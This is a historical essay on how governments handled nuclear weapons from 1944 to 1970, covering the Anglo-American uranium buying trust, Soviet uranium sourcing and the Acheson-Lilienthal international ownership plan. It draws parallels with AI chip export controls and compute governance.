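# Radical government responses to nuclear weapons, 1944–1970, and their lessons for AI governance

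## The atomic bomb and the choices governments faced in 1945

The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945, dropped two of them on Japan, and was the only country that had any from July 1945 to August 1949. During this monopoly and for some two decades afterwards, governments adopted or seriously considered measures they would have dismissed for almost any other technology. American officials set out to buy up the world's uranium, offered to hand atomic energy to an international agency, and listened to arguments for attacking the Soviet Union before it could arm itself. Congress made a field of knowledge secret by law. Other plans were to move people and factories out of the big cities, to leave the hydrogen bomb unbuilt, and to pursue general disarmament. A few of these efforts led to treaties that are still in force.

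Such measures can fairly be called "radical" because under each one a state or its citizens would give up sovereignty, property, openness or peace to a degree that governments did not accept for other weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that no other armament of the 1940s attracted proposals as intrusive as those for atomic energy, and that even the Charter of the new United Nations bound its members less tightly.

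### Fission and fissile material

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split in two, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Germany, and the announcement in early 1939 raised fears of a German bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017). The physicist Leo Szilard, who shared those fears, told President Franklin D. Roosevelt in the *Memorandum of Leo Szilard* (1939) that uranium could probably sustain a chain reaction. A reactor keeps the reaction steady and produces heat. In a bomb, the reaction multiplies within about a millionth of a second, until the explosion scatters the material.

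Only one isotope (variant) in natural uranium, uranium-235, can sustain the explosive reaction a bomb needs. It makes up less than 1% of the metal, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Engineers can make bomb material from natural uranium in two ways. One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them using the tiny difference in their weight. One plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, turned uranium into a gas and forced it through more than five million delicate barriers, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. The other way is to leave uranium in a reactor, where uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can separate it from the used fuel. The Americans did this at Hanford, in Washington State. The Hiroshima bomb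 used uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of high explosive, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tons, according to Burr (2005) in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*.

The hardest part of making an atomic bomb was producing the fissile material, uranium-235 or plutonium. The underlying science was no secret. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, warned the government in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. But producing the material required a large industrial base. That same month, the president of the chemical company DuPont told officials that it had to work with between 10,000 and 15,000 other firms to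 finish the Hanford plutonium plant on time. A government that knew how to build a bomb still needed a plant of this kind, and the plant's output limited how many bombs it could make.

Civilian nuclear plants can also supply material for bombs, since a power reactor produces plutonium as it runs and an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American study of March 1946 that proposed international ownership, said that the peaceful and military development of atomic energy are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Governments therefore could not simply ban the weapon and leave the civilian industry alone. Banning the technology outright was also unattractive, because many people in 1945 expected it to bring cheap power and new medicines.

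### The stockpile and the forecasts

The United States had fewer atomic bombs during its monopoly than outsiders supposed. The table compares the official figures, from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), with higher figures from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, compiled for a reference work. The official figures are the better guide, but both series show a tiny arsenal that began to grow quickly in 1948.

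| Year | American bombs, Department of Energy | American bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Few officials knew these numbers. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in January 1946 military planners drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities, which called for 98 bombs and another 98 in reserve.

The value of the American nuclear monopoly depended on how long it would last. The United States could take its time over any bargain if the Soviet Union needed twenty years to build a bomb, but its bargaining position would weaken every month if the Soviets needed only four. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, favored the longer estimate and in 1945 put the figure at twenty years, though his estimates varied. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves told the War Department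 in September 1945 that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to twenty years, and in November he told the Senate that fifteen to twenty was likely if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two senior administrators of American wartime science, wrote in September 1944 that the Soviets could build an atomic bomb in three or four years. Szilard estimated six years in October 1945, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five in 1946. In October 1946, American intelligence analysts predicted a Soviet bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. According to a CIA history, they kept that estimate without major change until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Franck and his colleagues came very close. They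 had allowed rivals three or four years from the first demonstration of the weapon, and the Soviet test came four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

Groves was the best-informed man in the country, but his forecast of when the Soviets would build a bomb was poor. Houghton blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would have to do everything as the Americans had. Groves had asked American industrialists about Soviet industry, and a DuPont official told him the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". Gordin judges Groves less harshly, because the problems he named, above all the shortage of uranium and the ruined state of heavy industry, were what slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves overlooked Stalin's ability to force an impoverished economy past these obstacles, and he seems not to have allowed for Soviet spies inside his own project. On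 this account, the physicists' forecasts were more accurate partly by luck, since they had judged the difficulty of the physics and given less weight to industry.

### From Bohr's memorandum to a United Nations commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Anglo-American project, wanted to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was built. He met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. In a memorandum of July 1944, which Bohr (1950) quotes in *Bohr Letter to UN*, he warned that without an agreement on control, the bomb would give its owners only a temporary advantage, which might well be outweighed by a permanent danger to everyone's security. His remedy was openness, and by March 1945 he was writing that scientific information would have to circulate freely and every major technical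 enterprise, industrial or military, be open to international control, with a standing committee of experts to keep the rules up to date. He did not work out who would disclose what first, or what would happen to existing weapons.

Churchill and Roosevelt turned Bohr down. In a secret agreement made in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, they refused to tell the world about the project with a view to international control, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944; "tube alloys" was the British code name for atomic work). Bush had not seen the agreement but suspected what they had decided. He feared that an Anglo-American monopoly would drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts, and on 30 September he and Conant sent an alternative proposal to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Under their plan, all nations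 would exchange scientific information through an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

Franck and his fellow Chicago scientists argued that only a lack of trust stood in the way of an agreement, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy what trust there was. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an arms race was certain, they added, it was better to delay the demonstration that would start it. They suggested rationing uranium ore as perhaps the simplest method of control, and acknowledged that states would have to surrender part of their sovereign rights. The Interim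 Committee, a group of top officials whom Stimson had convened that May, instead recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Stimson changed his mind more than once. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, he doubted that the United States could share anything with a police state and thought the American monopoly on the bomb might help to reform it. By 11 September he had abandoned that view. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) proposed that the United States, after talking to the British, go directly to Moscow and offer to stop all work on bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. The United States would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed that none would use one without the consent of the others. Stimson admitted that this gambled on Soviet good faith and might bring a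 Soviet bomb a little sooner. He cared less about whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to get the bomb than about whether they were willing partners when they had it. He thought an offer from a large conference of nations would fail because the Soviets would not take it seriously.

Truman's Cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, but mostly argued about a different question, whether to give away the secret of the bomb. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had meanwhile gone to a foreign ministers' conference in London hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets more pliable, but it did not. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and Byrnes came home with little interest in either threats or talks. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* quotes Bush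 as saying that American policy that autumn was "in a thoroughly chaotic condition".

Bush then drafted a policy himself, at a week's notice, for a meeting of the American, British and Canadian leaders. He proposed working through the United Nations in stages, beginning with open laboratories and ending with a promise by all nations to use atomic energy only for peace. Byrnes liked the plan partly because it postponed direct dealings with Moscow on matters of substance, which Stimson had thought essential. On 15 November 1945 the three leaders issued a declaration (Truman Library, 1945). They conceded that no nation could keep a monopoly of the weapon, and that safeguards alone could not guarantee protection against a country bent on aggression. They offered to exchange basic science at once, but would withhold industrial know-how until enforceable safeguards existed. A United Nations commission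 was to propose measures for inspection and for the elimination of atomic weapons.

In Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets put atomic energy last on the agenda and then, to Byrnes's surprise, accepted the proposed UN commission. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, their one condition was that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) in January 1946. Its resolution called for the commission to work in stages, which Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican, objected was too vague. According to a State Department record, Byrnes had to clarify that any international authority would also be established in stages, so that no country lost security along the way. The veto and the order of the stages were still unsettled when the American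 and Soviet delegates presented their plans that June.

### Why such ideas got a hearing

Timing was a large part of why governments considered radical responses to the bomb. It appeared at the end of a catastrophic war, when, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it, people were turning their thoughts to preventing another. Fifty nations had signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco in June 1945, weeks before the first atomic test, so a new world organisation existed but had no provision for the new weapon. Hiroshima had also shown that the danger was real, so nobody needed to argue the point from theory.

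Between October and December 1945, about thirty of the scientists went to Washington to lobby. Others gave interviews and radio talks, formed associations and started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of the bomb's effects. They found it easier to get a hearing than to gain power. The diplomat George Kennan, after meeting some of them in 1946, called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens", and Truman described the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, as a "cry-baby scientist". Zaidi and Dafoe, who collect these remarks, think the less idealistic supporters of international control mattered at least as much. These supporters backed it because it was popular, or because the Soviets would take the blame if it failed, and they dropped it quickly.

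American public opinion about the bomb was mixed. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans polled did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. Over 90% of the congressmen questioned also opposed sharing it. The public could consistently want to keep a secret it expected to lose, but these views gave politicians little reason to trade the secret while it still had value. In October, 67% favoured an agreement among the powers never to use the bomb, but only 17% favoured control through the Security Council, so a promise was much more popular than a means of enforcing it. By 1947 a majority thought that atomic bombs made war less likely, and a majority was also willing to start an atomic war.

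As late as June 1949, members of the House introduced a resolution to make developing the United Nations into a world federation a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. The federation would have had limited powers to make and enforce world law. More than a hundred members from both parties sponsored the resolution, including the future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held hearings that October, a few weeks after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, but Congress never adopted the resolution.

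### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train and run them with compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. A finished model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Superintelligence would be AI that exceeds the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. People compare AI with nuclear technology because both promise great benefits and great harm from the same science, and because rival states may race for them. Advanced chips also resemble fissile material in being physical things that are hard to make and that a government might count or withhold. The comparison has limits. For example, private firms lead in AI, whereas states ran the early nuclear programmes. Stolen model weights are also easier to use than stolen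 bomb blueprints, because the thief needs only enough chips to run them rather than a plant like Oak Ridge or Hanford. Zaidi and Dafoe nonetheless find the 1940s worth studying as a rare time when influential people in the state that held a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

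## The attempt to buy up the world's uranium, 1944–1949

If fissile material was the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, whoever held the ore could stop everyone else from building one. Roosevelt and Churchill acted on that idea in June 1944, when they created the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American agency for buying uranium and thorium outside their own territories. (A reactor can turn thorium into uranium-233, another bomb material.) The Trust was meant to supply the Manhattan Project and, increasingly, to leave no ore for anyone else.

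Adamson (2017), in *The secret search for uranium in Cold War Morocco*, points out that the supply of uranium ore was the main concern of the letter Albert Einstein signed to Roosevelt in 1939, before the project began. Until then hardly anyone had wanted uranium. Potters used about 140 tons of the oxide a year as a glaze, and the Belgian company Union Minière had closed the world's richest mine, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, because it had thirty years' supply in stock. The best Shinkolobwe ore was 65% uranium oxide or more, while miners elsewhere considered 0.03% a good find.

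### How the Trust bought ore

Groves chaired the Trust. His colleagues included an American insurance president, a geologist and a former director of the Bank of England. He explained its purpose in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). He wrote that the only sizeable known sources of uranium were the Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado plateau, and that he did not want the war to end with the American continent's ore used up and the Congo's still in the ground. Each government initially put in $12.5 million. Government lawyers had concluded that the president could make such an agreement on his own authority, so it did not go to the Senate. Congress did not monitor the spending either. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, partly to pay for a secret survey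 of mineral deposits in more than fifty countries.

The Congo contract was the Trust's great success. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944) sets out its terms. Union Minière's trading company would deliver ore containing about 3,440,000 pounds (1,560 metric tons) of uranium oxide, and the American and British governments would help it get the materials to reopen the mine. The two governments would also have first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until the company had delivered the full amount, and for ten years afterwards. Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and ordinary industry, but it could use the ore for energy only with American and British consent. In return, it would share on "equitable terms" in any commercial energy that the Americans and British produced from Congo ore. The three governments justified the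 agreement as "for the protection of civilization" and classed it as a military secret.

Elsewhere the Trust had to work country by country. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record Groves's December 1945 report to the committee of American, British and Canadian officials that supervised the Trust. In Travancore, an Indian princely state with thorium-bearing sands, the British were still negotiating, but mining had stopped and they controlled all exports. Brazil had signed an agreement on similar sands in July, and the Americans now had to start buying some. In Portugal the Trust wanted every uranium deposit, because together they held enough for a country to do extensive experimental work. Groves also noticed that governments around the world had begun to nationalise their uranium. Sellers could also bargain. The Belgians had asked for a guarantee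 in gold on two further contracts. American law did not allow this, and they accepted a 15% premium on the American share instead.

Groves told the committee that the policy was to seek exclusive control of all deposits, wherever they were, and asked its members to confirm it. They did, including Byrnes and Bush, although less than three weeks earlier the US government had conceded, in its joint declaration with Britain and Canada, that no nation could keep a monopoly of the bomb. Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, saw no alternative until some wider arrangement existed. The policy was a defensible hedge, but the Soviets could hardly have read it as a sign of good faith.

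Britain helped buy the ore but did not get an equal share. In July 1945 the committee allocated all of it to American weapons production while the war lasted, which, according to the State Department record, would leave Britain without a reserve. The Trust did work as a supply programme for the United States, since the Congo provided about two-thirds of the uranium that the Manhattan Project acquired.

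### What Groves's percentages measured

During the war, Groves expected the Trust to control 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the time the fighting ended. In December 1945 he gave the committee a new set of figures in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945). The first, 97%, was a share of what existing producers were then mining, though later accounts often quote it as a share of the world's uranium.

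| What Groves measured | Share held by the Trust's countries | Where the rest lay |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | Not stated |
| Large lower-grade uranium deposits that could soon be worked commercially | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
| Large low-grade uranium deposits that could be worked in ten years or more, whatever the cost | 35% (United States and India) | Soviet Union and Argentina |
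| World thorium supply | About 65% (India and Brazil) | Not stated |

Groves called all of these figures rough approximations and wrote that complete control was impossible. He also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. That figure matters more than the percentages because a rival needed only a few hundred tons of uranium to get started. The Trust could hold nearly all current production and still fail if that much lay elsewhere.

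The most important warning was in the third row of the table. Groves knew that the Soviet Union had large amounts of low-grade ore, but he thought it probably could not use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Committee members heard that working such deposits would require a revolution in extraction technique, and that there was no evidence of high-grade ore on Soviet territory.

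### Where the Soviet Union found its uranium

The Soviet project started almost without uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021) traces the project's origins to a small radium mine in Central Asia, and the country had no significant uranium mining when Germany invaded in June 1941. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wanted 200 tons of uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for the reactor that would make plutonium. In May 1945 his laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000).

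The Soviet Union got its first large supply of uranium from Germany. Soviet search teams, including physicists dressed as secret police colonels, followed the Red Army into Berlin in the spring of 1945. Two of the physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, found company records of a shipment of several hundred tons of uranium and had the manager arrested. Under interrogation he said it was in Neustadt. About twenty German towns had that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone, and the two men tried nine before they found the uranium at a tannery in Neustadt am Glewe, in barrels next to the lead used on the hides. They sent more than 100 tons of oxide to Moscow. Another team found nearly 100 tons in a bombed factory at Oranienburg, and Kurchatov put the total at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds.

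Some of Germany's uranium was ore from the Belgian Congo that the Germans had seized when they occupied Belgium. The Trust's contract could not control ore that had left the mine years before. American troops reached most of it before the Soviets did. Groves told Stimson in April 1945 that they had just captured about 1,100 tons. The Soviets got much less, but Oleynikov estimated that it was enough to start both of Kurchatov's reactors.

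New mines then opened in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, across the border from Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, where miners had been digging uranium ore since the nineteenth century. Saxony had the richest deposits in Europe, but according to the Historical Association's *Czech uranium*, nobody knew of them in August 1945. A Soviet-led prospecting office opened there on 14 September. The company that grew out of it, Wismut, dates the first production to April 1946 and gives that year's total as 17.2 tons of uranium. Groves's letter of December 1945 gave China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa as examples of places where new uranium might be found.

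The Soviet Union also mined the poor ore that Groves had discounted. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* describes how donkeys and camels carried it down mountain paths in Central Asia, with each donkey taking at most 100 kilograms. Volunteers would not go, and at the end of 1944 the whole industry employed only five hundred people. Stalin then gave the mines to the secret police, who sent prisoners and Crimean Tatar deportees to work there. In 1947 the Central Asian combine processed 176,000 tons of ore to get about 25 tons of uranium, or about 140 grams per ton. The best Congo ore held several thousand times as much per ton. By 1950 the combine was processing more than 600,000 tons a year and had 18,000 workers, of whom 7,210 were prisoners. A New York Review of Books review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* quotes his finding that "very few of these prisoners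 were set free".

The Soviet Union disregarded both expense and harm to people almost completely, which was the one condition under which Groves had thought its ore usable. Prospectors went on to find deposits in Ukraine, the northern Caucasus, eastern Siberia and on the Caspian shore between 1951 and 1953. Uranium, which had seemed rare because so few people had looked for it, turned out to be about as common in the earth's crust as tin.

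### How much time the Trust gained

Historians, Gordin among them, broadly agree that the shortage of uranium held the Soviet project back, but they differ on how the shortage ended. Oleynikov thinks the German uranium may have been the most important single factor in speeding up the project, or even in making it possible, and cites Khariton's recollection that Kurchatov thought it had saved a year. Medvedev gives more weight to mining. On his account, the plutonium reactor's first load in 1948 came mostly from the German stocks and the new Czech and German mines, and Soviet ore did not reduce the importance of imports until 1950.

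The Trust was only partly responsible for the Soviet uranium shortage, however. The Soviet Union had barely begun to mine its own uranium, and the Trust took away the chance to buy ore abroad, above all from the Congo. If 300 tons in 1945 saved Kurchatov a year, a similar purchase might have saved him about as much if he had had no other supply. Because he did have another supply, it might have saved less. Stalin did not give the project full priority until after Hiroshima, so earlier shipments might have gone unused. Even without the Trust, Belgium might have refused to sell to Moscow. The Trust probably delayed the project by some months, and a delay of more than a year is hard to defend. This estimate is an inference from evidence about the Soviet project, since nobody has measured the Trust's own effect.

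The Trust may also have harmed the Americans by making Groves too sure of himself. Bush, Conant and Szilard, who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner than he did, thought the Soviets could get high-grade ore. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the three men could not press the point because the project's secrecy rules confined each person to one part of the work. Groves could win an argument by pointing out that his opponent had not seen the evidence. Truman's belief in early 1946 that the monopoly would last came directly from Groves, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that Groves withheld intelligence from them too.

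Secrecy was only partial, since Bush was in the room when Groves's letter was read in December 1945. But Groves wanted to keep the survey even from American citizens, in case they tried to profit from it. That excluded independent geologists, who might have asked how thoroughly anyone had explored Saxony, and specialists in the Soviet economy, who might have questioned whether Stalin would care what a ton of uranium cost. Groves's data were reasonable for 1945, but he drew the wrong conclusions from them.

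The secret was also awkward for Belgium. Time's *Atomic Age Pure Science* reports that a Communist senator, Paul Libois, asked what was happening to the Congo's uranium. Spaak, by then prime minister, said only that the wartime agreement was still in force and that Belgium would revise it to fit whatever the United Nations decided.

### Advanced chips as the new ore

The closest counterparts in AI governance are American export controls on advanced chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that those concerned with controlling inputs treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares compute with uranium in detail. It argues that compute is well suited to governance because outsiders can detect it,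 count it and keep it from particular users, and because so few companies can produce it.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines for making them. The Trust bought up ore, whereas the US government forbids companies to sell the chips, which costs the Treasury little but the companies a great deal. Those losses make the policy harder to keep steady. Uranium had few industrial uses besides ceramics in 1944, while chips are now among the most valuable goods in world trade. Zaidi and Dafoe list the relative ease of controlling nuclear supplies without disrupting industry among the differences between the two technologies. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the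 proceeds. In 1943, before the Trust existed, Groves also backed a sale to a rival, a Soviet order for a few hundred kilograms of uranium compounds, but his reasons were not financial. According to Oleynikov, he thought a refusal would reveal how far the American project had got, and he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet research centre.

The supply of advanced AI chips is more securely concentrated than the supply of uranium was. The Trust's 97% reflected where people had happened to dig, and prospectors could undo it in a season. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. China cannot find such a factory by prospecting. It has to learn to build one, and progress has been slow. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that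 Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even so, a government that ignores cost can get further than a commercial forecast would suggest, and Kessler's estimate should be questioned on this point, as nobody outside the Trust was able to question Groves.

The chip controls look weakest against substitutes. Developers can use a larger number of poorer chips, much as a country could use low-grade ore, and they can also find ways to train a model with less compute, an option with no close parallel in uranium. After the first rules took effect, Nvidia designed the H800 chip to stay just within them. The US government banned that chip too in October 2023, but by then Chinese companies had bought many. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2,048 of them to train the model behind R1, which it released in January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, which OpenAI had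 previewed four months earlier. This shows that a country can be well behind in chips and only a little behind in models. The controls may still have had an effect, since DeepSeek might have done even better with unrestricted chips.

Smuggling is the nearest thing to the barrels in the tannery. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. A chip is far easier to hide in transit than its equivalent in ore. A data centre with tens of thousands of them is easier to find, because it needs as much electricity as a town, though finding one does not reveal how its owner got the chips. (Monitoring chips under a treaty belongs with the later history of verification.)

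Controls on chips have one advantage over controls on uranium. Kurchatov's reactors needed fresh uranium as they made plutonium, but the German stock was enough to start them, and the new mines could supply the later loads. Frontier AI developers need more compute for each generation of models, and their chips go out of date within a few years, so a single smuggled or stockpiled supply helps a country less than the German uranium helped the Soviet Union. A government that restricts chips can keep hindering the countries it targets for as long as its own suppliers stay ahead and its allies cooperate.

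Keeping allies may require giving them something in return. Belgium got a reopened mine and the promise of a share in atomic power. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), one of the proposals Hatz reviews, would have participating states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly limit other states' access to chips. Hatz notes the objection that such a club would divide the world into those with the technology and those without. The states left out would then have the same reason as the Soviet Union had in 1945 to find another source.

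## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international ownership of atomic energy

The Combined Development Trust tried to reserve the world's uranium for two governments. In March 1946 five consultants to the State Department proposed that an international agency own all of it and every plant that could turn it into bomb material. Groves, who chaired the Trust, was one of the five officials who signed the letter commending their work to Byrnes.

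In January, Byrnes had formed those officials into a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare whoever would represent the United States on the UNAEC. The other members were Bush, Conant and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Byrnes asked them only to study controls that would protect the American government. At their first meeting, they decided they could not judge controls without a plan, and appointed the consultants to write one.

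David Lilienthal chaired the board of consultants. He ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that operated dams and power stations. Oppenheimer was the board's only physicist. The other members were Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto; and Harry Winne, in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. Historians call the result the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two chairmen.

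*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes how the five men who wrote it reached agreement. They were far apart at the start and expected only to list the alternatives with their strengths and limits. For just over seven weeks they did almost nothing else. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned scientists, engineers and geologists, and studied the physics until the laymen among them could follow it. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan, and they believed that others who studied the same facts would have a similar experience. This was optimistic, because Soviet diplomats would have neither the full access to secret files that these five Americans had nor seven weeks together. Four of the five also helped to run large technical organisations, which may be why they saw such an organisation as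 the answer.

### Why inspectors could not police a ban

The consultants began with the most common proposal at the time, that states would promise not to make atomic bombs and an international agency would send inspectors to check that they kept the promise. But a reactor makes plutonium whether its owner wants electricity or weapons, so the inspectors would have to establish what each owner intended. They would also have to follow the material through every stage from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. One enrichment plant of the Oak Ridge type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

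Few people seemed likely to want to be inspectors. Barnard and colleagues called the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task" and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. Americans would resent foreigners with special privileges asking questions in their factories and mines as much as anyone else would, and with every question the inspectors would imply that the host government might be lying. The inspectors would also fall behind technically, and they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

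Rivalry was a deeper problem than staffing. If each state could run its own dangerous plants, each would build up capacity in case the agreement failed, and each would suspect the others of preparing to cheat, which would give it a reason to cheat first. Better instruments could not solve this problem. The consultants concluded unanimously that inspection could not be the main protection while states ran such plants. They still wanted inspectors, but with far fewer things to inspect.

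### Dangerous and safe activities

The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. Some people at the time talked of extracting atomic energy from clay, and if that had been possible, nobody could have controlled atomic energy. The consultants also doubted that anyone could soon reproduce on earth the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun. The United States achieved fusion in a bomb in 1952, but a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered hydrogen bombs too.

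A bomb-maker had to get the raw material, turn it into enough fissile material of the right quality, and make that into a weapon. The consultants classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any of these three problems, or could do so after minor changes. They applied this test to equipment and materials, whatever the operator's motives.

| Activity | Who could carry it out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
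| Mining and refining uranium and, with less strictness, thorium | The international agency only | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The international agency only | Produces fissile material |
| Running reactors to make plutonium, and extracting it | The international agency only | Produces fissile material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The international agency only | Solves the problem of the weapon |
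| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | No use in a bomb |
| Running small research reactors | States and firms, under licence | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel (treated to make it hard to use in bombs) | States and firms, under licence and supervision | Two or three years' work to turn the fuel into a few bombs |

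Safe power reactors could run only on fuel made in dangerous ones. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so about half of any large nuclear power industry would be an international monopoly. They also expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as knowledge grew. They admitted that it would be hard to write rules for moving it and to decide which changes needed governments' consent.

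### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants called their agency the Atomic Development Authority and placed it under the United Nations, with its own charter. Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, search for new ones, and run the mines and refineries. It would own and operate every enrichment plant and plutonium reactor, eventually including Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would also study atomic explosives, because the consultants reasoned that an agency ignorant of new kinds of bomb would not recognise the early signs of one.

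States and companies would do the rest under licence. A university that wanted a research reactor would submit the design through its government, and the Authority would approve it, suggest improvements and lease the fuel. The Authority's scientists would visit as research colleagues and also inspect the reactor. The consultants expected this mixture of work to attract better people than policing alone would, and to keep them at the front of the field.

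Under the Authority, no state may mine uranium, so anyone who finds a secret mine has found a violation. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light". The state would still be years away from a bomb, and would have to hide a refinery, a reactor and a separation plant, each of them also illegal. If only bombs were banned, the mine would be legal, and the government could say the ore was for a power station. An inspector would then have to follow the uranium through a refinery, a reactor and a chemical plant and show that some plutonium was missing, by which time a bomb might be close.

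Under the plan, surveyors would still have had to find any uranium mines. The consultants understood that rich ore occurred only in special geological conditions, and hoped that surveyors would need less access as they ruled out regions. The Soviet Union mined poor ore in Central Asia, which suggests that the search would have had to cover far more ground. A geologist free to travel there could still hardly have missed mines of that size. The difficulty was that the plan required a right of access to any region, and the secret police ran the Soviet mines.

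International ownership would have given less protection against small enrichment plants. The consultants thought enrichment plants would probably always be huge and consume enormous amounts of power, though they noted that no law of nature required this. Engineers later developed gas centrifuges, which need much smaller buildings and much less electricity. The plan would have made a secret centrifuge plant illegal, just like a secret mine, but the plant would have been harder to find.

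### Seizure and the balance of plants

A government could also seize the Authority's plants on its territory. The Authority could not stop it, and the consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread plants and stockpiles among nations according to a plan in the charter. If one state seized those within its borders, its rivals could seize those within theirs. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. The Authority would try to lengthen that delay by keeping its stocks small and in forms unsuitable for weapons.

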